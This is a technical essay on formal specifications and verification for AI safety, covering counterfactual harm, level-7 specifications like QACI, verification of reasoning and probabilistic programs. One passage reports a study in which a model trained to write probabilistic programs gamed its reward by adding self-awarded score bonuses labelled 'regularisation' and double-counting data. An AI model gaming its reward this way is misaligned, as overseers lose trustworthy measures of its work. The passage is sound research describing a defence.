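Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), names a form of specification that can separate the two: an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a counterfactual in which the system does nothing. For the robot, this could be

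$$\Pr(\text{fallen}_{\text{robot}} \wedge \neg\,\text{fallen}_{\text{nothing}}) \le 0.0001$$

The subscripts refer to two versions of the same day, one in which the robot acts as it does and one in which it does nothing. The robot fails because the true figure is five in 10,000. ARIA's wording would also fit a bound on the difference between the two fall rates, which the robot would easily meet because it halved the rate. Such a bound would let the falls the robot prevents offset the falls it causes.

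However, nobody can observe the same day both with and without the robot. A trial could establish that she falls 20 times without the robot and ten times with it, but the robot could have caused anywhere from zero to ten of those ten falls. Concluding that it caused five requires a causal model of why she falls, and that model is an axiom.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that reward functions usually cannot express temporal or counterfactual requirements like these. They also want specifications that can be fully satisfied, so that the machine has no reason to keep optimizing. Once the risk of a fall is below the bound, the robot gains nothing by tying the woman to her chair.

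### Two definitions of harm

A fall is easy to recognise, but a specification for a more general machine may need to cover harm of any kind. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm done by an action $a$ by comparing it with a default action $\bar a$. If the outcome was $y$ and $U$ is the person's utility, the harm is

$$h = \sum_{y^*} \Pr(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\ \max\{0,\ U(\bar a, y^*) - U(a, y)\}$$

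It is how much better off the person would have been under the default, averaged over what might have happened, with cases where they would have been worse off counted as zero.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but doctors prefer the first because it kills nobody. With "no treatment" as the default, the first treatment has an expected harm of 0 and the second has 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have lived. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. This gain is 0.3 for both treatments ($0.3 - 0$ and $0.4 - 0.1$), so a machine that maximises survival rates them equally.

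Richens and colleagues therefore subtract $\lambda h$ from the utility, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the machine avoids harm. In their model of the drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect cut the expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective computed from actions and outcomes alone will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. For anyone who accepts their definition of harm, this is a strong reason not to rely on an ordinary reward function for safety.

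Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms a person if

- the person ends up below the default utility, and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Strict" harm also requires that the alternative would really have turned out at least as well as what happened. To test for causation, the modeller checks whether the outcome would have been different under the alternative, and may hold some other facts as they actually were.

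That allowance helps when something else was about to do the same damage. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob is no worse off than he would have been, yet nearly everyone would say that Alice harmed him. Beckers and colleagues get this verdict by holding fixed the fact that Eve took nothing. The basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm, but their more general version, which ignores the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, also gives the intuitive answer.

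Now suppose Alice doesn't give Bob any golf clubs. If she is a friend, the natural default is that he gets none, and by either definition she has not harmed him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that he gets them, so she has harmed him. The action, the outcome and the causal model are the same in both cases. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about a customer who leaves no tip, which harms a waiter in the United States but not in much of Europe. Both groups think the verdict should depend on the default, but neither has a general rule for choosing one.

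ARIA's formula takes the machine doing nothing as its default, so a robot that watches a woman fall without helping has done no harm. That default is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but wrong for a robot her family bought to catch her.

The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and slightly injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer's model has two options, the fence or a much worse collision, so the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. Adding that third option makes the harm strict. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures harm by taking the default utility or the alternative's utility, whichever is lower, and subtracting the actual utility. If being uninjured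 has a utility of 1 and Bob's injury leaves him at 0.5, the harm is 0.5.

Each group offers a counterexample to the other's definition of harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare allergic reaction. Under the definition from Richens and colleagues, the doctor did no harm if following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues answer that the default here should be no treatment. They describe an officer who leaves a drowning soldier in a river, where one enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue and another will fire if he doesn't. The soldier dies either way, but the rival definition lets us hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, which implies that the officer harmed the soldier. An engineer could use either definition in a specification, provided somebody first works through cases like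 these and settles the defaults.

### A formula for everything people want

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, a formula that completely encodes everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3. Tamsin Leake, of the alignment research group Orthogonal, has worked out a proposal for level 7 called QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Leake doesn't try to list human values. The formula defines them as whatever a person would conclude after enough thought, and defines that conclusion mathematically:

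1. A person receives a large file that serves as a question, works on it for a fixed interval, say a day, and saves another file as the answer.
2. The formula considers every computable description of a universe, giving more weight to simpler ones, and locates the two files inside them.
3. It swaps the question for a different one, runs the universe forward and reads the answer that the person would have written instead.
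4. In these counterfactual days the person can put further questions to other counterfactual days, so that the thinking can go on for as long as it needs to. The final answer is a utility function, and the AI's objective is to maximise it.

Nobody could carry out this calculation, so the AI would have to estimate its result, much as a mathematician can bound a number that is too hard to compute. One attraction is that the AI cannot change the answer by manipulating people now, because the answer is a fixed mathematical fact about a past interval.

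Each step faces serious objections. The same files might also turn up in simulations, or in simple universes whose inhabitants put them there to influence the answer. Paul Christiano has raised this worry about this kind of prior in general. A person who deliberates through thousands of relayed days may reach conclusions that nobody today would accept, and that one person would be deliberating for everybody. If the AI's estimate is poor, it will maximise the wrong function, which is the King Midas problem again. Developers don't know how to train a system to pursue a given formula. The worst problem for a programme built on checking is that nobody can compute what the formula implies in any particular case, so nobody can show that the formula is wrong.

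### Checking the specification itself

People can look at the consequences of smaller formulas. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) is named for the task of translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check. Lahiri starts from the fact that only the user can say whether a specification is right. If someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], they might want [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4].

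TiCoder settles such questions by generating several candidate programs, finding an input on which they disagree, and asking the user whether a particular output is correct. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the developers only had to answer questions about examples, without reading formal logic.

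The same approach would work for the robot. A tool could search for behaviour that the formulas allow and show it to the daughter, such as the robot hiding the walking frame or standing by while her mother topples over. Each case she rejects is a counterexample, and the engineer has to change the specification to exclude it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems look for cases where two candidate specifications differ. Ammann wants such tools because, as machines take over the search for proofs, the specification and the assumptions become the main things people still have to trust.

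Some specifications fail because they require too little. Lahiri describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that every element of the result be in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the result to include every common element.

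An automated test caught this. The test checks that the specification accepts a correct example, such as the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] with the result [2, 3]. It then corrupts the result, say to [2] or an empty list, and counts how many corrupted results the specification rejects. (Lahiri calls the two properties soundness and completeness, but this is not the soundness of inference rules.) Across the whole evaluation, the method found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors. The method needs correct examples, and its corruptions must resemble the mistakes real programs make.

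Verification engineers call a requirement vacuous if a system meets it for an irrelevant reason. For example, a robot with a broken microphone meets the requirement "Whenever the woman calls, the robot comes within a minute" if the formula defines a call as a sound that the microphone picks up. Verification tools can detect many such cases by replacing part of the formula, here "the robot comes within a minute", with something absurd. If the formula still holds, that part did not affect whether the system met the requirement.

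Where the machine already has an objective of its own, people need to test that objective. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for a kind of "driver's test" that would do this with few questions. They call a robot's policy $\pi'$ aligned to within $\epsilon$ if, from every state $s$,

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \epsilon$$

where $R$ is the human's reward function, $V^*_R$ is the most reward that any policy could expect and $V^{\pi'}_R$ is what the robot's policy can expect. Exact alignment means $\epsilon = 0$.

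They assume that the robot maximises a weighted sum of features that the human also uses. Take two features, minutes spent and vases broken, and a human who prefers a ten-minute route that breaks nothing to a five-minute route that breaks one vase. The routes differ by $(5, -1)$, so a robot with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ agrees with the human if $5w_1 - w_2 > 0$. Weights of $(-1, -10)$ give 5 and pass, while $(-1, -3)$ give −2 and fail. The inequality has to be strict because a robot with weights of zero scores 0 and has no reason to prefer either route, so a test that accepted 0 would pass a robot that might do anything.

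Brown and colleagues proved that a short set of such inequalities can verify exact alignment for every robot of this kind, whether the tester reads its weights or asks it which of two courses of action it prefers. They also showed that observing which actions a robot chooses is not enough. The test depends on honest answers and on the robot having a reward function of this form. Nobody knows how to read such weights out of a large language model, so the result is still mainly of theoretical interest.

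### Nobody can write down "beneficial"

All these checks work best on requirements that can be stated fairly precisely, and "beneficial" isn't one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on so many facts about the world that the specification would need an enormously detailed world model. The engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also choose something measurable that usually goes along with harm, but a capable machine may then find harmful advice that the measure misses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

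Russell conceded a version of this in his 2023 Senate testimony, saying that nobody knows how to write a useful criterion that would prohibit exactly the systems that pose an existential risk, or how to identify the earlier systems whose further development could lead to one. He instead proposed some basic requirements, such as that an AI system must not copy itself or break into other computers, and that its provider must be able to shut down every copy. He called these requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety. Ammann's 2026 thesis does not supply the missing criterion, and its applications begin with cybersecurity.

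Defenders of formal specifications mostly answer that a specification can be useful without covering everything. When an AI system translates a program from C to Rust, the specification need only require that both versions do the same thing and that the new one has no security flaws of certain known kinds. Other narrow specifications could require that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that a machine does not make the DNA of certain pathogens. Sometimes the requirement is easier to state for the whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a self-driving car hits nobody, even if they cannot specify what its pedestrian detector should do. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need somebody to formalise what the system should do.

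This is a good case for narrow specifications, but they leave out much of Russell's original aim. A proof would show that the machine never does certain listed things, not that it does anyone any good. The household robot could satisfy every formula about falls and kitchens while turning away the woman's friends or emptying her bank account. People would have to think of such harms and add rules against them, so Russell's objection to fixed objectives still applies to general-purpose systems. To be beneficial, those systems would still have to learn their objective from people.

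### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even a narrow specification contains numbers that no engineer can derive. The daughter, in effect, chose the limit of one fall caused by the robot in 10,000 days, but her mother might gladly accept five because the robot prevents 15 others. Her mother might also prefer a higher risk of falling to having a robot always beside her. The manufacturer would probably prefer a looser limit than either of them would.

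Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, which people should ideally set by collective deliberation. The specification could be a curve showing how many accidents of each size society will tolerate per year. Ammann's programme includes research on how groups with different interests could deliberate about such limits, and on mathematical bargaining rules for combining their preferences when those preferences are only partly known.

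Russell thinks society should set the criteria and a company should have to prove that its system meets them before selling it, as makers of medicines and aircraft must. He told senators "so be it" if a company can't do that.

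## Separating axioms from inference steps

If a company had to prove its system safe before selling it, the proof would consist of axioms about the world, such as how fast a patient's body removes a drug, and inference steps. If the system stores its knowledge as explicit statements and reasons from them by sound rules, reviewers can test the axioms and the steps separately. Specialists compare each axiom with the evidence, and proof-checking software verifies the inference steps. Because the rules are sound, a false conclusion means that at least one axiom is false.

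Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, add that such a system can record where each piece of its knowledge came from, so an auditor can trace even a long argument back to its sources. A neural network offers no similar record, so when it gives a wrong answer, nobody can easily tell whether the error came from a wrong fact or from faulty reasoning from correct facts.

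### A valid proof about an infusion pump

Suppose a pump feeds a drug into a patient's blood, and the specification requires that the concentration never exceed 5 mg/L. The designers take three numbers as given:

- the drug spreads through a volume $V$ of 50 litres;
- the body clears the drug at a rate $k$ of 0.1 per hour;
- the pump delivers a dose $r$ of 20 mg per hour.

They also assume that the patient starts with none of the drug in the blood, and that the concentration $C$ obeys

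$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{r}{V} - kC$$

where the first term is what the pump adds and the second is what the body removes. Multiplying through by $e^{kt}$ and integrating from zero gives

$$C(t) = \frac{r}{Vk}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right)$$

The bracket is always less than 1, so the concentration stays below $r/(Vk) = 20/(50 \times 0.1) = 4$ mg/L, which is under the limit. A proof checker can confirm all this without any information about drugs or kidneys. If a designer mistakenly wrote the upper bound as $rk/V$, the checker would reject that line.

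If the pump is connected to a patient whose clearance rate is only 0.05, the level climbs towards 8 mg/L and passes the limit after about 20 hours. The proof is still valid, but one of its axioms is false for this patient. Doctors face the same problem with carboplatin, a cancer drug that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. *Prevention and Management of Carboplatin Nephrotoxicity* explains that weak kidneys keep the drug in the body longer and raise the patient's exposure to it.

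A blood sample could have revealed in time that an axiom was false. At ten hours, the designers' axioms predict 2.53 mg/L, but this patient would have 3.15 mg/L. That reading alone would not identify the false axiom, because a patient with normal clearance and a volume of 40 litres would have almost the same level at ten hours, yet would never exceed the limit. Another sample at five hours would distinguish the two, at about 1.8 mg/L for the patient in danger and 2.0 mg/L for the other. Tracing an error to a single axiom can therefore take more evidence than detecting the error.

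The proof also shows how much the designers need to know. The level stays under 5 mg/L whenever $r/(Vk) \leq 5$, which for this pump means that $Vk$ is at least 4 litres per hour. The designers could replace their exact figures for $V$ and $k$ with this weaker axiom, which is true of more patients.

### How doubt about axioms adds up

Nobody knows such things for certain. Suppose a proof uses $n$ axioms and the probability that axiom $i$ is false is $u_i$. The conclusion can be false only if at least one axiom is, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound:

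$$\Pr(\text{conclusion false}) \leq u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n$$

If a conclusion depends on 100 axioms, each false with probability at most 0.1%, the conclusion could be false with probability up to 10%. If the axioms fail independently, this bound only drops to $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. Without assuming independence, the bound for a proof that needs 2,000 such axioms is 200%, so it gives no useful limit on the probability of error.

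The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives two results that refine this bound. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, the doubt about the conclusion can equal the sum of the doubts about the premises, so no better general bound exists. Premises that back each other up get less weight. Suppose an argument concludes that a pump runs at the right rate and at least one of its two alarms works, with 1% doubt about the rate and 2% about each alarm. Simple addition gives a bound of 5%. Because the conclusion still holds if only one alarm fails, the refined theorem gives each alarm half weight, and the bound falls to 3%. Premises that the argument doesn't need get no weight.

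These formulas do not depend on the number of inference steps. Even if a checked proof uses an axiom a thousand times, the doubt about that axiom counts only once. A proof checker is more useful for longer arguments, because every unchecked step adds its own risk of error. A thousand unchecked steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of error, will contain at least one mistake 63% of the time.

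### Axioms that contain probabilities

The axiom $k = 0.1$ treats all patients alike. A better axiom would describe how clearance varies between patients, and a machine would need both probability and logic to reason from it. Probabilistic programming, Russell's preferred tool, supplies both. The program contains the axioms, and a separate inference algorithm works out what follows from them. *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning* (Staton, 2025) lists examples of such algorithms.

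In *Unifying Logic and Probability*, Russell gives the example of a program that rolls three dice. Each run makes some random choices and so produces one possible world, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices. Someone who learns that the dice add up to 13 can ask how likely the second die is to be even. The inference algorithm discards the worlds that don't fit the evidence, which leaves 21 equally likely worlds. The second die is even in 12 of them, so the answer is 57%.

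His own models can also be unsure about which things exist. A database that lists William and Junior as Bill's children implies that Bill has exactly two. In an "open-universe" model he could have any number from one upwards, because William and Junior may be the same person and Bill may have children nobody has mentioned. Anyone looking for fraud has this problem, since a website has a list of logins and not of people. Cut to its main lines, Russell's fake-accounts model looks roughly like this:

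```
how many people exist      ~ 10^Normal(3, 1)
h, the honest share        ~ Beta(20, 1)
person p is honest         ~ yes with probability h
logins that p owns         = 1 if p is honest, else ~ 10^Normal(2, 1)
login a recommends login b ~ yes with probability 0.99
                             if they trade and have one owner
```

The sign ~ means "is drawn at random from". According to the top line, there are about a thousand people, give or take a factor of ten.

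Suppose two logins trade with each other and each recommends the other. Before this, the odds that they had a common owner were 1 to 99. Russell leaves open how often logins with different owners recommend each other, so suppose it is 5% of the time. Each recommendation then multiplies the odds by $0.99/0.05 = 19.8$. After two, the odds are about 4 to 1, or 80%. If honest traders on this website recommend each other 30% of the time, the same calculation gives only 10%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The website's owners can find out which axiom to use by counting recommendations among customers they know to be honest.

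Explicit models can be short enough for people to read. Russell estimates that the rules of chess take about one page in first-order logic, a standard language for statements about objects and their relations, but $10^{38}$ pages in the language of finite automata.

The strongest practical evidence for open-universe models comes from the monitoring of nuclear tests. A UN organisation uses sensors around the world to detect earthquakes and explosions, and 90% of the detections are false alarms. NET-VISA, which Russell developed with colleagues, models how seismic events produce these signals. In 2009 the UN's automatic bulletin missed 27.4% of the 27,294 events between magnitudes 3 and 4, and NET-VISA missed 11.1%. NET-VISA also placed North Korea's test of February 2013 within 0.75 km of the tunnel entrance. Following the test-ban treaty's rules, one of its axioms is that explosions are equally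 likely everywhere on Earth, which no intelligence analyst would accept.

### What sampling does to soundness

An algorithm can list every outcome of three dice, but larger models have too many possible worlds to list. Russell's toy model of burglar alarms has 317,680,374 possible worlds, with at most three geological regions and four houses in each region. Most systems therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits more likely worlds more often, and count how often the statement in question is true in the worlds visited.

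The count converges to the right answer under fairly mild conditions, but Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024) note in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* that such methods typically offer no strong guarantee about the error after a finite time. This weakens the case for separate testing, because the output is an unproven estimate and a wrong answer may come from either a false axiom or a walk that was too short. Russell also conceded that general-purpose inference "remains too slow" and that most real applications, including NET-VISA, need their own algorithm.

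Researchers can restore soundness by computing bounds on the answer instead of an estimate. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, 2022) describes a tool that computes provably correct lower and upper bounds on the true answer. The bounds exposed a wrong result from Pyro, a well-known probabilistic programming system. Pyro's algorithm depended on an undocumented assumption that every run of a program makes the same number of random choices, which is false for many programs with loops.

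For example, Zaiser and colleagues discuss a puzzle in which someone throws a die until it shows 6, and every throw happens to be even. How many throws did it take on average? The right answer is one and a half, because a long run of throws will probably include an odd number. Many people answer three because they imagine a die with only the faces 2, 4 and 6. In a survey on a mathematics blog, only 27% answered correctly.

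To bound the probability that the very first throw was the 6, follow the program for three throws:

1. The chance of an immediate 6 is 1/6.
2. The chance of finishing within three throws, all even, is 13/54.
3. The chance of having thrown only 2s and 4s so far, and so still going, is 1/27, or 2/54.

The total chance of an all-even run is at least 13/54, if none of the unfinished runs end with every throw even, and at most 15/54, if all of them do. Dividing 1/6 by each of these bounds puts the answer between 60% and 69%. Following the program for longer narrows the range around the true value, 2/3.

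Bounds like these are as trustworthy as a proof, but they take a lot of computation. Zaiser and colleagues' method does not handle continuous quantities such as a drug's concentration, and they warn that their sharper bounds do not scale to very large programs. The case for trusting the answers from a model as big as NET-VISA is its track record.

### Axioms that contradict each other

Reviewers who test axioms one at a time may approve a set that cannot all be true. "Birds can fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins cannot fly" sound fine separately, but together they imply that Percy the penguin both can and cannot fly. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof checker would accept every step of a proof from these axioms that a dose is safe. Since Percy can fly, "Percy can fly or this dose is safe" is true. Since Percy also cannot fly, the dose must be safe.

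According to *Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning* (2020), a first-order version of OpenCyc, a large collection of everyday knowledge, is inconsistent, and any such collection of real complexity probably will be too. The paper proposes discarding derivations of a contradiction that are unrelated to the question.

A contradiction among axioms can show that reviewers were too confident in them. If the axioms cannot all be true, at least one is false, so by the union bound their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 100%. If reviewers gave each of 100 contradictory axioms a 0.1% chance of being false, their estimates add up to only 10%, so they were on average at least ten times too low.

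Automated solvers find many contradictions. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a small language model trained to work with such a solver. In a test with twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people, the solver reported that the premises ruled out both a hypothesis and its negation. The language model then had the solver check the premises without the hypothesis, which confirmed that they were inconsistent.

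A contradiction shows only that a group of axioms can't all be true, so finding the faulty one is a separate task. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) gives a contradictory set of a few short sentences, such as "Pam is a secretary", and argues that even experienced engineers could write such a set without noticing the contradiction. In its method, an expert answers further questions. Two answers are enough to single out one sentence in the example.

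Other defects never show up as contradictions. *Automatic White-Box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies* (Álvez, Hermo and colleagues, 2017) examined a 7,420-axiom knowledge base that had already passed a large set of test questions. *Black-box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies Using WordNet* (2017) describes tests of this kind, in which theorem provers try to prove both a statement known to be true and its negation. A proof of the negation reveals a defect, but if the provers can prove neither, the question remains unresolved.

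Álvez and colleagues instead generated tests from the form of each axiom, including statements that ought not to follow from the knowledge base, and tried to prove them. They found several defects. One axiom made any two members of a brood siblings, without requiring them to be different, so every animal was its own sibling.

Probabilistic programs are less prone to contradiction. Russell points out that every well-formed program in BLOG, a language for open-universe models, defines exactly one probability distribution. That distribution cannot be inconsistent, though it may describe the world badly.

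### What the axioms leave out

Besides its three numbers, the infusion proof depends on the starting drug level and on there being only one pump. If an earlier injection has left 6 mg/L in the patient's blood, the level is over the limit before the pump starts. If the designers had forgotten to state the starting level, the proof checker would have rejected the proof, because the derivation fails without it. But the checker would not have detected a failure to consider that a nurse might connect a second pump, because the equation has no term for one and the proof goes through without that assumption being stated.

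Everyday knowledge is full of exceptions like this. Probabilities handle the ones people foresee, for example by giving a bird a 2% chance of being flightless. They don't help with the rest because a model can draw conclusions only about the variables it contains, as Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*. A basketball fan who hears that the star player is out will change their forecast, but a model without a variable for absent players can't use the news.

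Software can search for some omissions. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reverses a planner's usual task of avoiding inconsistent states and searches for a series of permitted actions that leads from a consistent state to a contradictory one. In a hospital model, such a search might connect a pump to one patient while it is still running in another room, which would reveal that the action "connect" lacks a precondition. The search finds an omission only if the resulting state contradicts another axiom. Connecting a second pump to the same patient contradicts no axiom, so the search would miss it, and the best protection is to keep taking blood samples.

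### When a symbol changes its meaning

An axiom can also become false without anybody touching it. Since 1989 doctors have calculated carboplatin doses with the Calvert formula:

$$\text{dose (mg)} = \text{target exposure} \times (\text{GFR} + 25)$$

GFR is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute. Calvert and colleagues derived the formula from 31 patients whose GFR they had measured directly with a radioactive tracer. Where that test was hard to get, notably in the United States, doctors substituted an estimate based on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter slowly.

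By the end of 2010, American laboratories had adopted a more accurate way to measure creatinine, which lowered readings by about 0.2 mg/dL. *Clinical questions and good practice statements of clinical practice guidelines* describes how the lower readings made the same patients' kidneys look healthier, so the unchanged dosing formula produced doses that were too high. The estimated GFR is inversely proportional to the reading, so if a reading drops from 0.8 to 0.6, a GFR of 90 becomes 120. For a target exposure of 5, the dose then rises from 575 mg to 725 mg, or 26%. The US Food and Drug Administration responded by setting a maximum of 125 for the GFR that doctors may enter.

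A proof checker could not have detected the problem, because it treats "GFR" as a string of letters and every calculation followed the formula correctly. Maintainers of a large store of axioms would have to record how each quantity is measured and re-examine the axioms whenever the method changes. But the explicit formula made the repair easy, because regulators could see which input had drifted and limit it with a single rule.

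### The cost of writing knowledge by hand

The most familiar objection to explicit knowledge is that somebody has to write it down. In the 1980s, many companies built expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules collected by interviewing specialists. The rules were slow to collect and hard to maintain.

Douglas Lenat took on a much bigger version of the task in 1984 with Cyc, which was meant to contain the common sense that people never bother to put in books. For example, Lenat (1995) notes that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. He thought Cyc needed a million more such statements. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for use after 31 years.

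Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) estimates that Cyc eventually took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to accumulate about 30 million assertions, and judges the project a failure. At less than seven dollars an assertion, the cost of entering them was probably not the main problem. Lenat expected Cyc to eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading and running experiments, but it never reached that point. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on other researchers because it was a closed system.

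Russell replies that explicit knowledge need not be handwritten. He argues that science is a modular body of statements with clear meanings, and that people learned it from data. In NET-VISA, people wrote the structure of the model and the system learned its parameters from past events. Learning the structure as well is much harder, and in *Unifying Logic and Probability* he admitted that little was known about how to make it computationally feasible.

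### Language models that draft the axioms

Language models have since made it easier to produce explicit structure. Wong and colleagues built a system that writes a new probabilistic program for every question. Given a story about a sporting contest, a language model translates the observations and questions into code, adds background knowledge that may matter, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, lists which quantities depend on which, and writes the program. A standard inference algorithm then computes the answers. If the story mentions an injury, the program can include a variable for it.

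In three experiments, the system's answers matched people's judgments better than a language model's answers alone did. But people's judgments can be wrong, and the system chooses among drafts using a language model's scores, so it never compares its axioms with the world. *CASSANDRA* (2026) measures success more objectively, by prediction and planning in two simulated businesses. An explicit model built with a language model's knowledge did both better than the baselines.

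*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) points out that people can also inspect and edit such programs one part at a time. This may be necessary because a language model trained to write axioms that fit the data can learn to cheat. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026), Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues trained a small model to write programs that explain three yes-or-no observations. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the program assigned to those observations. No probability is greater than 1, so a program that reports a valid probability can score at most 0.

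By the fifth training step, some programs no longer defined proper probabilities. A few later scored between +7 and +20, as though the observations had a "probability" between about 1,100 and 485 million. These programs added a bonus to their own score, sometimes under a label such as "regularisation", and some also counted the same observation twice.

The researchers solve this by checking a program's form separately from its content. They designed a restricted language in which a program must use each data point exactly once and cannot add arbitrary amounts to its score. They proved that, for any program in this language, the probabilities of all possible data sets add up to 1. Software can confirm that a program obeys the rules from its text. A simpler checker for an existing language rejected all 20 cheating programs in a test set and accepted an honest one.

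The restrictions exclude some legitimate models. Of 1,163 existing models in Stan, a widely used statistical language, 62% fitted the rules with little or no change. A program that passes may still describe the data badly, but its score will fairly reflect how badly.

### How far well-founded AI has got

Russell requires well-founded AI to have precise components from which designers can derive the properties of the whole system. He also requires it to run on verified software, in a digital ecosystem whose hardware accepts only certified programs.

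On a small scale, designers can already derive a system's properties from those of its components. Suppose one component of an infusion controller estimates from blood samples that $Vk$ is at least 4 litres per hour, and is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. Another keeps the dose at or below 20 mg per hour, and fails at most 0.1% of the time. If the equation and the starting level are right, the union bound gives a probability of at least 99.8% that the drug level stays under the limit.

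Russell wants the same for general-purpose agents, and in 2022 the AI2050 programme made him a senior fellow to work on it. His core hypothesis is that such agents need to know things and reason with what they know. For example, nobody could have invented the gravitational-wave observatory by studying earlier ones, because none existed.

The project's page, AI2050's *Stuart Russell*, lists five papers. They cover a sampling method for probabilistic programs, a way to generate programs by editing their syntax trees, the theory of reinforcement learning, how little knowledge agents need to coordinate, and evidence that a chess-playing neural network has learned to look ahead. Some of this work could become part of a well-founded agent, but none of the papers presents such an agent, and the chess paper studies the kind of black box the project was meant to replace.

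Neural networks trained end to end, from raw input to final output, now dominate general-purpose AI. Russell's prediction of a return to modular designs relied partly on the failings of deep learning in 2022, when he called its language understanding "brittle and often parrot-like". Language models have improved so much since then that this part of his argument is now weak. NET-VISA's success doesn't strengthen it, because NET-VISA beat software built on seismological expertise, not a neural network trained on the same data. His other reasons, rigour and transparency, don't depend on which approach performs better.

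Performance also matters less if the explicit part of a system is used only to veto outputs. A neural network could choose the infusion rate by whatever method works best, while a few lines of verified code reject any rate above $5Vk$. The patient's protection from an overdose would then depend on the axioms behind that limit, however the network chose the rate.

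## Checking the reasoning steps of language models

A language model does not store its knowledge as axioms. Before answering a hard question it usually writes out a chain of thought, a series of sentences leading to the answer. These sentences mix premises with inference steps and leave many premises unstated. Several groups have built software that separates the two afterwards, so that people can trace a wrong answer to a false premise or a bad step. It works in five stages:

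1. Divide the answer into steps.
2. Translate each step into a logical formula. This is autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary language into a formal language that a proof checker can read.
3. List the premises the step needs, including unstated ones.
4. Ground each premise in a source, such as the question, a document or common knowledge.
5. Test whether the step follows from its premises and the earlier steps.

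The first four stages rely mainly on a language model, which can make mistakes in any of them. Only the fifth stage, which a solver or proof checker carries out, is sound.

### One short argument

Suppose a company's policy reads "Employees may work from home if they have been here for two years and have finished their training." Its files show that Ana joined in March 2021 and Ben in May 2025. In December 2026 a manager asks a chatbot whether they may work from home, and it answers:

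> Ana has been here for over two years and has finished her training, so she may work from home. Ben has been here for less than two years, so he may not.

A solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, and can often prove that none exist. To test a step, it looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the step is false. If none exists, the step follows from the premises.

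| Step | Formula | Premises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | years(Ana) ≥ 2 | Joining date, today's date | Follows |
| 2 | trained(Ana) | None in the files | Ungrounded |
| 3 | home(Ana) | Steps 1 and 2, the policy | Follows |
| 4 | years(Ben) < 2 | Joining date, today's date | Follows |
| 5 | not home(Ben) | Step 4, the policy | Does not follow |

Step 3 is valid, but it depends on step 2, so the manager needs to look up whether Ana has finished her training. For step 5, the solver finds a situation in which Ben has been there for 19 months and may work from home anyway. That is consistent with the policy, which covers only people who meet both conditions.

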